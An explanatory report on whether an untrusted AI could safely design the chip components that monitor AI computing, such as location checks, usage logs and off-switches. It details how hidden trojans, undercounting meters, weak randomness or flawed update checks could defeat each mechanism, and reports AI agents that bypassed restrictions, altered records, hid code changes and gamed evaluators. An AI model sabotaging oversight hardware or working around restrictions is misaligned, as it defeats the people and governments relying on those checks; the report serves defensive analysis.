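# Could an untrusted AI design the chips that monitor AI computing?

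## The question, the mechanisms and the path from specification to chip

Suppose a company asks an AI system to design the security block of an AI chip. AI chips are the processors that train and run large AI models, mostly in data centres. The security block is the small part of the chip that stores its secret keys and uses them to sign messages. After some days, the AI returns a complete set of design files, which pass the company's tests. The company, and any government that plans to rely on the chip's signed messages, must then decide whether a factory should make chips from the design.

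A mistake in the chip's arithmetic would give its owner slower or less accurate results. A hidden flaw in the security block could let an outsider copy the key, and anyone with the copy could forge messages that look exactly like the chip's own. Engineers call a deliberate, hidden change to a circuit a hardware trojan. It usually does nothing until a trigger condition occurs, such as a particular number arriving at an input. The designer here is an untrusted AI, meaning one whose work people check as if it might contain deliberate flaws, whether or not it does. How far they can use its work depends on how well they can catch such flaws, and may differ from one part of the chip to the next.

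### Three kinds of mechanism

Governments and researchers want AI chips to carry hardware-enabled mechanisms, features in or around a chip that report or limit who uses it, where, and for what. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, include mechanisms in network cards and switches as well as in AI processors. They add that updating firmware, the low-level software that runs on a chip, could provide some mechanisms without changing the silicon.

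Tamper evidence supports all the other mechanisms. A device is tamper-evident if physical interference leaves a trace that an inspector can find, such as a broken seal or a cut wire in a mesh around the package. The owner of an AI chip can drill, heat or probe it in private for years. O'Gara and colleagues count protection against tampering among the open problems because the attackers may have a state's resources.

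Location verification lets an owner show roughly where a chip is, typically by timing the chip's signed replies to known servers. The United States restricts exports of powerful AI chips, and there is evidence that large numbers have reached controlled countries anyway. An honest owner could use a location report to show that the chips have stayed where they should be.

Usage logging records how many operations a chip or a cluster of chips has performed, over what hours, and with how many chips connected. An auditor could use the log to check a developer's account of a training run without seeing the model. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations, and auditors could use hardware logs to check compliance with a rule like that.

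Location reports and usage logs both use attestation as their last step, in which the chip signs a statement about its identity or software with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone relying on that statement has to trust the circuit that stores the key, the circuit that signs, and the firmware that assembles the message. All three are in the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must all work correctly for it to be secure. The block that the company gave to the AI is a central part of that base.

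### From specification to finished chip

*Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (Ghimire, Mirfasihi and colleagues, 2025) traces the standard route of a design from written requirements to packaging and test. This section follows one small part along that route, a counter that records how many operations a chip has performed and that nobody can turn back.

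The specification defines what a design must do and must never do. For the counter, it might require that the number rise with every operation and that no instruction lower it. People usually write specifications in ordinary language, and an AI could draft one or fill in what people left open. Gaps matter even for a simple counter. A 64-bit counter can reach about 1.8 × 10^19. On a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, a counter that counts each operation would reach that limit in about five hours and start again from zero. If the specification doesn't cover this case, the designer decides what happens.

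Engineers then write the design in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes a digital circuit's behaviour clock cycle by clock cycle. They often buy ready-made blocks from other firms. The counter takes a few lines of RTL. An AI writes RTL much as it writes software, and this stage is the easiest place to slip in a condition that resets the counter when a certain number appears on a certain wire.

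Synthesis software converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. An AI that runs this software or edits its output could change the gates without changing the RTL, so a reviewer who reads only the RTL would miss the change.

The next step is the layout, the geometric drawing of the chip that goes to the factory in a handover called tape-out. Until this step, the design describes only logic. The layout introduces distances, delays and currents, which make side channels possible. A side channel is a leak of information through timing, power use, radiation or another physical effect. A chip built from the layout may compute every signature correctly and still reveal the signing key through tiny changes in power draw. AI agents already run layout tools and decide what to change when signals arrive too late.

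The factory turns the layout into masks, plates that carry the pattern of each layer, and prints the patterns on silicon. Software adjusts the shapes on the masks so that they print properly, and an AI could contribute to that software. The AI that designed the chip takes no physical part in manufacturing, but it may have written the test program that sorts good chips from bad.

Besides its silicon, the chip needs firmware and an enclosure. The firmware starts the chip, reads the counter and puts the number into the signed report. An AI can write the firmware and revise it long after manufacture. The enclosure holds the seals and sensors, which an AI might design but people build. An untrusted AI could therefore act directly at every step that consists of files, but it could affect the physical steps only through files, software or people that carry out its instructions.

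### AI in chip design at the end of 2026

Machine learning entered the commercial tools in March 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*. That month Synopsys, one of the main suppliers of chip-design software, launched a product that learns from earlier runs how to improve speed, power and area. In 2021 a Google team reported in *Nature* that a learning system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, as well as or better than human engineers. Other researchers, including a group at the University of California, San Diego, found that older methods did as well or better in their own tests. The Google team replied that the critics had not run its method as published. Language models contributed to a first tape-out in 2023, though Ghimire and colleagues note that this early work still needed a lot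 of human intervention.

By March 2026 an agent could take a small processor from specification to layout. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave the agent from their company, Verkor, a 219-word requirements document for the processor. Twelve hours later it had produced several versions, each complete down to the layout. The agent wrote the RTL and the tests, compared the processor's behaviour with that of a reference simulator, ran the layout tools, and revised the RTL when the timing reports were bad. The best version reached 1.48 gigahertz, slightly below the required 1.6, and performs about as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011. Its layout uses an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs, so the design did not lead to a physical chip.

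Designing a chip with AI does not require special equipment. Kai-Chieh Hsu, who has no institutional affiliation, took small processors from RTL to layout on one workstation with a consumer AI subscription. In May 2026, Verkor moved on to an accelerator for running AI models, which its agent built in 80 hours. *CHIA* (2026), which presents an open framework for AI-driven hardware design, cites Verkor's report on the accelerator.

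Work on larger processors starts from existing code. Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *From Seed to BLOOM*, used agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to improve BOOM, an open processor with more than a decade of human development behind it. In less than a month, without human involvement, the agents rewrote the RTL until the processor ran a standard set of benchmark programs 2.34 times as fast, but took up a third more area. Some of the performance bugs they found came from the original human design. The gain in clock speed did not carry over to a different manufacturing process. The agents had worked with timing data for an old, open 130-nanometre process, because suppliers keep the data for modern ones confidential. When the researchers ran the result through a commercial 16-nanometre process, its slowest signal path was about 14 percent worse than the original design's.

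People still decide what to build and when to stop. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), the human set the goals, proposed directions and approved the work, while agents both wrote and verified the RTL. One group of models coordinated and reviewed the work, and another implemented it.

AI has also helped design an AI chip that has been manufactured. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, a processor for running language models, which it and its partner Broadcom took from initial design to tape-out in nine months. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the company's models explored implementations, shortened the cycles of measurement and verification, and optimised the chip's arithmetic circuits. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), of the newsletter SemiAnalysis, count about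 16 months from the hiring of the first team, which is still very fast for the industry.

The tool suppliers now sell such agents. In July, Synopsys (2026) showed one that runs the entire verification cycle. The company's wider range also covers analog layout and manufacturing, according to EE World's *AI agents automate silicon-to-systems engineering workflows*. On September 30, Synopsys and OpenAI agreed to develop a model together that will operate the design tools until the work is ready for an engineer's review. Cadence, a competitor, offers what Electronic Specifier's *Industry’s first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* describes as a virtual engineer at the highest of its five levels of autonomy. Everyday practice lags behind the product launches. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) found that 82.8 percent of 604 survey participants use AI in verification beyond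 the pilot stage, but only 9.0 percent call it broadly integrated.

For the company in the opening example, this means an AI may have written the design, the tests and the review. In the Verkor project, a subagent reviewed the plan for the multiplier, reported no critical issues and recommended approval. Such reviews help catch mistakes, but approval from a second copy of the same model is weak evidence that a design is sound if the model is trying to get a flaw through.

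### Where a flaw could come from

An AI might introduce the flaw on purpose. The present record makes distrust reasonable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The real-world impact was minimal, but Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* sums up the pattern as working around a restriction instead of stopping, and a designer that does this might treat a prohibition in a specification the same way. In separate work on test scenarios, Anthropic describes agents that altered records and hid a code change.

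Someone else might have poisoned the AI's training so that it produces sound designs until a certain phrase or project name appears, and then weakens them. Tom's Hardware's *Cadence reveals Maestro* reports that Cadence derived its own chip-design models from an open-source model that it will not name, and that customers can train them further on their own data. In principle, someone could poison the models at any stage of training, and a buyer who does not know what the original model is can hardly examine it.

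Flaws in a chip can also be honest mistakes. In the 2026 industry survey by Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group, only 5 percent of respondents on custom-chip projects achieved success with their first silicon, down from 14.4 percent in 2024, according to WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development*. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) puts verification at roughly half of project time and cautions against attributing the trend to a single cause. Verkor's agent made a typical error while designing its processor. After a jump, the processor executed an instruction it had already fetched instead of discarding it. Comparison with the reference simulator exposed the bug at an early register write. In a security block, the same kind of bug could let a forbidden instruction run just after the check that should have stopped it.

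A check on the design doesn't need to establish which of these caused a flaw, because the flaw is in the files regardless. If some input resets the usage counter, a test that tries that input reveals the fault whether the designer was malicious, poisoned or careless. The same holds for formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a design meets a stated property in every case the model covers. Motive is also hard to determine. Cui and colleagues sealed off their evaluation environment because agents exploit quirks in an evaluator to score well, which is neither sabotage nor an honest mistake.

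People must look harder for deliberate flaws than for mistakes, because mistakes can fall anywhere, while a saboteur picks the spot that tests are least likely to reach. Cui and colleagues ran their final processor through some 30 trillion instructions of benchmark programs. If it contained a trojan triggered by one particular 64-bit number, and each instruction presented a new random one, the entire run would have a roughly one in 600,000 chance of triggering it, since there are about 1.8 × 10^19 such numbers. Tests that suffice for accidental flaws may therefore be nearly useless against deliberate ones, though checks that can deal with deliberate flaws will generally catch accidents too.

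Most research on deliberate flaws concerns human adversaries, such as dishonest factories, smugglers and rival states. Its results about files and circuits should also apply to an AI designer, since a trojan is the same circuit whoever designed it. This is an inference, and it is weakest where a defence depends on human limits, such as a saboteur's limited time or possible fear of prison. An AI given a copy of the checker can try thousands of variants against it.

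### Controllable tasks and three questions

A task is controllable if people can use an untrusted AI's work on it while keeping the chance of an undetected, exploitable flaw acceptably low. The term applies to a task together with the checks around it, so the same AI may be usable for one part of a chip and unusable for another. It could redesign an adder, since software can prove that the new circuit gives the same result as the old one for every input. A random-number generator for secret keys is a worse candidate, because its output could pass every statistical test and still be predictable to someone who knows how the sequence starts. The acceptable level of risk depends on the use. A government would accept a higher risk in a log that helps to plan inspections than in one that replaces them.

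Whether a task is controllable comes down to three questions.

1. Is the specification right?
2. Does the design do only what the specification says?
3. Does the chip match the design?

A specification can fail without any misconduct by the designer. Krishna and colleagues included a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, and without that line their agent sometimes produced a processor that was much worse at branches. Cui and colleagues first asked for more instructions per clock cycle. Their agents achieved this, but with clocks up to 2.5 times slower, which cancelled the gain. Both teams noticed because speed is easy to measure. If a specification fails to forbid a way of reading out the key, no benchmark score drops, so people have to think of the prohibition themselves. Red-teaming, in which skilled people or AI systems try to break a system, is one way to find what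 they left out.

Even with a good specification, it is hard to show that a chip does only what was specified. Ordinary tests compare a design's results with the expected ones, so they are good at showing that the requested functions work. But an extra function gives no wrong result until it is triggered. Formal verification can rule out such functions, but only within the limits of its model. For example, a proof about the logic of the RTL does not cover a leak through power use, because the RTL does not describe power.

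Proofs and tests on design files also can't establish what the factory made. Somebody could have changed the masks, or swapped the chips on the way to the data centre, whether a person or an AI drew the design. People can open finished chips and compare them with the layout under a microscope, or rely on trusted fabrication, in a factory that the relying party controls or has vetted. A government that does neither may not know which circuit is signing the reports, even if it has checked every line of the RTL.

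## Design studies of where a hidden flaw would defeat each mechanism

A hidden flaw does damage only if it is in a part that the mechanism depends on. Most of what is known about which parts those are comes from design studies, in which researchers describe a mechanism, often before anyone has built it, and then look for ways around it. The studies mostly consider attacks by chip owners, smugglers and rival states, but by the same inference as before, their lists of what must work correctly should also hold when the designer is an AI. If an AI hid the flaw, though, a smuggler profits from it only after learning of it, whether from the AI, from someone who poisoned the AI's training, or by finding it independently.

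### Location verification

A location check measures how quickly a chip can answer a landmark, a server at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number it has never used before. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature. The landmark checks the signature against the chip's public key, which the manufacturer put in a register, and records how long the exchange took.

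No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from a landmark. If the round trip takes time T and signals travel at speed v, the chip is at most vT/2 away. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the limit is 1,500 kilometres at the speed of light in a vacuum (300,000 kilometres a second), or 1,000 kilometres at the speed of signals in glass fibre (about 200,000 kilometres a second). Each landmark's limit is the radius of a circle around it, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

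*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares distance limits based on the speed of light in a vacuum and in fibre. No signal can beat the vacuum limit, but ordinary internet traffic is so much slower that correctly located chips would often fail the check, perhaps more than half the time. The fibre limit gives a smaller radius, but an owner with a private radio link could cheat it. A chip 1,400 kilometres away on a straight radio path could answer in 9.3 milliseconds and would seem to be within 933 kilometres. Internet routing can also make delay a poor guide to distance. IAPS gives the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai as about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than from Seoul to Bratislava, which is some nine times as far away.

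An owner who controls the cable can delay the chip's answers. This increases T, so the circle grows but still contains the chip's true position. The owner can make the chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. IAPS therefore suggests a hard time limit. If a chip registered in Tokyo answers a Tokyo landmark too slowly, the regulator treats its location as unproven, whatever the reason for the delay.

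This protection holds only if the regulator uses the circles to rule places out. Some methods instead use the delays to estimate the chip's position, and an owner can shift that estimate by delaying the answers to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites experiments by Gill and colleagues, who added delays to move a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection.

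With a hard limit in place, a cheating owner needs an answer to reach the landmark sooner than the distant chip could send one. The owner could copy the chip's secret key onto an ordinary computer near the landmark, which would then answer for the chip while the chip runs in another country. Alternatively, if the owner could predict the challenge, the distant chip could sign it in advance, and a computer near the landmark could send the stored signature at the right moment. The landmark chooses the challenge, so the chip's designer can't make it predictable unless the same AI also wrote the landmark's software.

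Allowances for signing time create a less obvious weakness. Suppose the landmark subtracts 5 milliseconds from each measurement, the signing time given in the specification. If the chip can sign in 1 millisecond, the owner gains 4 milliseconds, enough at the speed of light to hide 600 kilometres of extra distance. The faster signing circuit would look like good engineering. A cautious regulator would subtract nothing and accept a larger circle of possible locations.

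The trusted computing base on the chip is small. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the chip only has to prove its identity reliably. That depends on the key store, signing circuit and firmware described earlier, plus the source of randomness that produced the key. The network and the chip's own clock don't have to be trusted if the landmark does the timing. Outside the chip, the register and the landmarks must also be trustworthy. IAPS cites work showing that an attacker who controls a third of the landmarks can shift a chip's estimated position by about 700 kilometres.

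The flaws that defeat a location check are therefore those that expose the key or make it guessable. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores whether a processor's physical quirks could help identify it.

Location verification is also the mechanism closest to use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes adding it to existing chips through a firmware update. It reports that in March a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification on exported advanced chips. IAPS estimates that setting up and running a software-only system for several years would cost under $1 million. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software-only systems as feasible in the near term and versions with strong tamper resistance as still needing research.

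An AI could write that firmware, and the manufacturer could later fix a flaw in it. But a fix helps only if the chip's owner can't reinstall the old version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, appears to have protection against this, but that the protection is probably not secure enough.

### Usage logging

A usage log starts with a meter, a circuit that adds to a stored number whenever a certain event occurs, such as an arithmetic operation, a clock cycle or a transfer to memory. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip generates a pair of keys and shares the public one before any measurement begins. Firmware then reads the meter at intervals and has the reading signed with the secret key. The auditor checks the signature and subtracts the previous reading to see how much the chip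 has done since.

The signature proves which chip sent the number, but not that the number is right. The 64-bit counter from the previous section could give a wrong total even without a trojan, because it returns to zero after about five hours at 10^15 operations a second. In a full day at that rate, the chip performs 8.64 × 10^19 operations and the counter wraps four times. An auditor who reads it once a day sees an increase of 1.26 × 10^19, or about 15 percent of the true total.

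The speed in this example is realistic. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts the H100 at 1.98 × 10^15 simple integer operations a second. At that rate, the counter would wrap in 2.6 hours. The lost counts could also hide a reportable training run. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy 10,000 chips for about 116 days at 10^15 operations a second each. If all of them had this counter, their daily readings over the run would add up to 1.5 × 10^25, well below a reporting threshold of 10^26.

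A reviewer would find little to object to in the RTL, since 64-bit counters are common and this one contains no trigger or unexplained wire. An hour-long test would show it counting every operation correctly. Nobody could tell from the code whether the designer meant harm. But the flaw is easy to catch for anyone who thinks of it. A tester can set the counter just below its maximum and let it run until it overflows, and a specification requiring that the count never fall would rule the design out. Petrie and Aarne allow 12 bytes for a similar count, which would last about 2.5 million years at 10^15 operations a second.

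The trusted computing base of a usage log includes everything on the chip that a location check needs, since the log uses the same kind of signature. It also includes the meter, the memory that keeps the count when the power is off, the logic that can reset the count, and the meter's connections to every unit that can do the work it measures. The connections are the difficult part because an AI chip has arithmetic units all over its surface. If one unit isn't connected to the meter, or the meter undercounts one kind of operation, the owner can do computation that the log doesn't record. Reviewers can't find such a gap by studying the meter alone.

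A flaw that causes undercounting defeats the log even if the key stays secret. Unlike a stolen key, though, it may produce records that conflict with other evidence. Petrie and Aarne point out that power use is hard to falsify without physically changing the hardware. A chip that reports using 15 percent of its capacity while drawing nearly full power should raise questions if someone compares the two figures.

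### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Location checks and usage logs each serve one purpose, but a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a general-purpose monitor that people can reprogram as rules and AI methods change. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, developed the idea. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the three-part study to which Petrie and his co-authors contributed.

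The proposal places each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller chip, the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor observes what the AI chip does, checks it against rules, and can sign statements such as "this model was trained with fewer than X operations" without revealing the model. It can also enforce the rules by blocking work that breaks them. The enclosure is meant to stop the owner from reaching either chip. To support checks on past use, it only needs to show traces of tampering. To enforce rules on future use, it must detect an intrusion and disable the AI chip before the intruder gets any further.

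In the design that Petrie and Aarne favour, the guarantee processor controls an "interlock", a component on the only path for data into and out of the AI chip. The network card is a good place for the interlock because other firms can replace the card without the chip designer's help. The interlock can encrypt all traffic so that only approved chips can read it. They estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic with the wider network would take about 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power, and that encrypting traffic on its faster links to neighbouring chips would take about 3 percent.

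Their most detailed example is counting the operations used to train a model across many chips. A single running total would count some operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back marked "3,000". If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. Each interlock therefore keeps a list with a separate entry for every chip, attaches the list to whatever it sends, and keeps the highest number it has seen for each entry. For a million chips, the list takes about 30 megabytes.

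An owner could still split one large run into several smaller ones and feed the result of each into the next as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne propose that large amounts of outside data either pass an audit or be delayed. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 operations this way would take at least 30 months.

The interlock removes much of the AI chip from the trusted computing base, because the guarantee processor can treat the chip as a black box. But the guarantee processor must itself be trusted, and it needs substantial hardware and software. To spot-check the AI chip's arithmetic, it should ideally be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. It also needs cryptographic circuits, a reliable clock, a random-number generator, storage for months of logs, and software that can tell from a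 list of operations what kind of work the AI chip is doing. Several kinds of flaw would defeat the mechanism: a path around the interlock, a mistake in judging the work, an update check that accepts the wrong signatures, or a blind spot in the enclosure.

#### Open designs and updates

The authors want the guarantee processor's design to be open so that anyone can inspect it and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also consider using reprogrammable chips, whose regular structure is easier to examine, and having three processors from different manufacturers vote on each result.

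Even if a design is open to inspection, its designer may have hidden a subtle weakness that inspectors will not recognise. Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that rival states build the design together and justify each choice to one another. A choice with no good technical reason would then arouse suspicion. This would probably work less well with an AI designer, because an AI can give a plausible reason for almost any choice.

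Their alternative may transfer better to chips designed by AI. Two rival blocs each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, every output passes through both, and the device locks if the outputs differ. A company could similarly ask two unrelated AIs for one version each. A trojan in one version would be detected as soon as it changed an output, but not if it only leaked a secret. The part that compares the outputs becomes critical, but it is far simpler than either processor. The weak point is that AIs with similar training may make similar mistakes, or might even cooperate.

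Petrie and colleagues expect AI to help develop flexHEGs. In their sketch of how this might happen, AI systems write the software that checks workloads, and other AIs examine that software using at least as much computing power as was used to write it. They do not say how people would know that the examining AIs are reliable.

Updates let people repair a flaw after manufacture, but attackers can also exploit them. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept new firmware only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. The processor computes a short digest of the firmware and checks each signature against the digest and the signer's public key. It ignores signers who are not on the list and counts each signer only once. Without that last check, one party could sign k times and take control of the rules. The omission would look like an ordinary mistake, and every normal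 update would still install correctly.

Petrie and colleagues give every three months as an example of how often to update, while Dalrymple's talk *flexHEG* (2025) suggests that rules might change every ten minutes, for use in emergencies. Frequent updates let known flaws be fixed sooner, but they also make the update check the most valuable target in the system. Some proposals include a minimum set of permissions that no update can revoke, to protect owners from an overbearing authority. A flaw in those permissions would be permanent unless the owners agreed to fix it.

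#### The enclosure and the timetable

Aarne and Petrie expect that experts can check the logic of an existing guarantee processor, but they are less hopeful about the enclosure, because physical security is a less settled science and less about it can be proved. Heat makes the enclosure harder to secure, because an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, which air or liquid must carry out through the wall meant to keep intruders out. An AI could propose the pattern of wires and sensors in that wall, but reviewers would have to look for blind spots by attacking real samples.

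Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that flexHEGs should be ready by 2027 to catch the large data centres then in planning, but their estimates extended past that date. They allowed one to three years for a tamper-evident enclosure and two to four for a version that operators could add to existing chips, if integration went well. Building the monitor into the AI chip itself would take one to four years of design and manufacture, and it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stopped mattering for the most advanced AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. IFP, a US think tank, has published a proposal for a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to develop a prototype for industry to adopt.

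Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. AI could shorten this part of the timetable most, given that Verkor's agent laid out a small processor in twelve hours. It could do little to shorten the years that factories need, or the years before owners retire their old chips. The temptation to use an untrusted AI is therefore strongest for the component that the rest of the system relies on.

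### Licensing and embedded off-switches

Offline licensing limits a chip to the amount of computation allowed by its licence, a signed message valid only for that chip. A meter tracks how much computation the chip has used, and when the allowance runs out, a throttle slows or stops the chip until it receives a new licence. The owner can deliver the licence on a storage device, so the chip needs no internet connection.

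O'Gara and colleagues require the chip to check each licence's signature, device number and serial number. The signature shows that the licence came from the authority. The device number prevents the owner from using the licence on a second chip, and the serial number prevents reuse on the same chip, which rejects any serial number lower than the last one it accepted. The trusted computing base consists of the circuits that make these checks, the memory that stores the authority's public key and the last serial number, the meter, and the throttle. An owner who can reset that memory, or make the chip accept an invalid licence, needs no further licences.

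If a chip relies on a single security check, an attacker has to defeat only that one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of independent security blocks across the chip, each controlling a small but essential function, such as steering data left or right.

1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero, and it refuses to do its job.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out through the chip's owner to the licensing authority.
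3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring and raises its allowance.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops again.

A block needs roughly 9,000 logic gates for its cryptography, or about 40,000 transistors in all. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors. To unlock a stolen chip, an attacker would have to alter thousands of separate circuits without damaging the essential ones beside them. On the most advanced chips, those circuits are too small for most common editing tools to resolve.

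The repetition does not protect against the designer, however. If all ten thousand blocks come from the same RTL, they all contain the same flaw, so whatever opens one will open them all. Petrie recommends mixing several designs in each chip, some with different cryptography and some with none, mainly in case a cryptographic method fails. The mixture would also help against a careless or malicious designer, but only if different designers supply the variants, because one untrusted AI could put a different flaw in each.

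In a location check the landmark chooses the random number, but here the chip does, so its random-number generator is part of the trusted computing base. Petrie uses 128-bit numbers. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an old one is about one in 10^25. If a flaw reduced the randomness to 32 bits, there would be only about 4.3 billion possible numbers, and each would have come up more than 8,000 times on average. An owner with access to a collection of old licences could then nearly always find one that matches the chip's new number.

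The blocks also depend on the authority protecting its signing key and on somebody checking the layout for useful routes across the chip that avoid the blocks. Petrie also wants the blocks to be unable to shut down a lawful user's chip or leak data from it. Any design from an untrusted source raises these concerns.

### Comparing the trusted computing bases

The table compares the mechanisms as their designers describe them. The entries on patching and visibility are partly inferences from those descriptions.

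| Mechanism | What must work correctly | Class of flaw that defeats it | Can people patch it after manufacture? | Would the flaw show in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Key store, signing circuit, randomness behind the key, firmware, landmarks | The key leaks or is guessable | Firmware yes, circuits no | Hardly: forged answers look genuine |
| Usage logging | Key store, signing circuit, firmware, meter and its links to all arithmetic units | The meter counts too little or resets | Firmware yes, meter usually no | Possibly, if someone compares power use |
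| flexHEG | Guarantee processor and its software, interlock, enclosure, update check | A way around the interlock, a wrong judgement, a false update, a blind spot | Software mostly, circuits and enclosure no | Sometimes, through duplicate processors or inspection |
| Offline licensing | Licence check, protected memory, meter, throttle | The chip accepts a forged or used licence | Only the parts in firmware | Only if it blocks lawful users |
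| Embedded off-switches | Licence check, random numbers and allowance in each block, routing of all work through the blocks | The same flaw in every block | No | Only if it blocks lawful users |

Real products can have a larger trusted computing base than a diagram shows. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected environment in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. Anyone who relies on those functions must also trust that processor, which is itself large and complex. The standard adds that commercial suppliers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. A research design called Ascend-CC keeps the main processor out of the trusted computing base by giving the accelerator control of its own memory.

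A patch can also come too late. New firmware can stop a chip from leaking its key, but it can't make the copied key secret again, so every earlier location report from that chip becomes doubtful. Nor can an update fill the gaps that a faulty meter has left in the log. The embedded off-switches can't be patched at all, because their logic and public key are part of the silicon. Petrie chose this design so that nobody could misconfigure the key.

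Hidden flaws are hard to find through ordinary use, because the people who see the chip working often benefit from the flaw. A customer will quickly complain if the off-switch wrongly stops their chip, but if it lets a smuggler's chip run without a licence, nobody who knows has a reason to report it.

### Which parts are small enough to check

Experts could check some of these parts completely. The update check takes about thirty lines of code, plus standard routines for digests and signatures. A usage counter needs perhaps a thousand gates, and a security block around nine thousand. People can read designs of this size line by line and state exactly what each one must do. For example, they can require that an allowance rise only after a valid signature on the current random number. Formal verification can then cover every case in the model, if the specification is complete.

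Checking a licence is also safer than signing a report, because it needs only a public key, which doesn't have to be kept secret. A block that signs location reports or usage logs holds a secret key, which can leak through a side channel even if reviewers have checked all of the block's logic.

Random-number generators show most clearly that small size is not enough. The one that Petrie cites has only about 70 transistors, but its unpredictability comes from physical noise that the RTL does not describe. To depend less on it, people can combine the outputs of several generators from unrelated suppliers, so that one sound source is enough, or avoid randomness altogether. In one of Petrie's variants, each block combines its identity number with a never-repeating count of the licences it has used. Counting five years of daily licences would take about 2,000 bits of write-once memory.

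The guarantee processor with its software, the server's main processor and the enclosure are too large or too physical to check completely by these means. The routing around the off-switches and the links between meter and arithmetic units are moderately hard to check, because each connection is simple but reviewers have to find all of them across the chip. The company that asked an AI for a complete security block could check the counters and the licence logic thoroughly. However, it most needs to be sure of the key store, the signing circuit and the random-number generator, which need further checks even if the design file is correct.

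## What theory says can be proved about an untrusted design

The company that received the security block could start by testing it. Suppose the AI has added a circuit that resets the usage counter when one particular 64-bit number arrives. At a billion tests per second, trying all 2^64 possible numbers would take about 585 years. A million testing machines could finish in about five hours, but the AI could use a 128-bit trigger instead. The same machines would then need about 10^16 years, while the added circuit would grow by only about a hundred gates.

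Formal verification avoids this problem because it analyzes the circuit's structure instead of trying inputs. Engineers use several methods to answer different questions about a design.

### Equivalence checking

Equivalence checking determines whether two descriptions of a circuit, usually the RTL and the netlist, compute the same function. Suppose the RTL describes an output that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1, and the netlist builds this from simpler gates as "(a or b) and not (a and b)". The checking software connects both versions to the same inputs and adds a gate that outputs 1 whenever they disagree. It then looks for inputs that make this gate output 1. None of the four possible input combinations does, so the two versions are equivalent.

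For larger circuits, the software uses a SAT solver, a program that works out whether any combination of ones and zeros makes a logical formula true. If someone has added the 64-bit trigger only to the netlist, the two versions can disagree only when the trigger wire is on, which requires all 64 input bits to match the hidden number. The solver can work out each bit from the gates that compare them, so it can find the number in about 64 short steps.

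If the AI put the trigger in the RTL, however, a faithful netlist contains it too, and the check passes. Equivalence checking protects the steps after the RTL. It can check the RTL itself only if people have a trusted version to compare it with, such as the original version of an adder that an AI has redesigned.

### Property checking

Property checking establishes whether a design can ever reach a forbidden state. For the usage counter, the property might be that the count never falls from one clock cycle to the next. The software searches for a stored count and a set of inputs that would break this rule. In the AI's design, it would find both the trigger and the overflow described earlier, even if nobody had suspected either flaw.

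A trojan can also stay inactive for years. A hidden 56-bit counter that advances once per cycle at one gigahertz would run out after about 2.3 years, and could then reset the log. A bounded check that follows the design through, say, its first thousand cycles would miss this, but attempting a proof by induction would expose it. Such a proof must show that the property holds when the chip starts and that no single step from any state can break it. Those states include the one just before the counter runs out, so the flaw appears immediately.

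Induction can raise false alarms, because some of the states it considers never occur. Suppose the count could fall only if two flags were on together, and the design never turns both on at once. The engineer must first prove that the flags are never on together. Engineers call such a fact an invariant, and finding invariants has traditionally been work for experts. It gets harder as designs grow, since every extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. Engineers therefore tend to prove properties of small blocks and rely on simulation for the whole chip.

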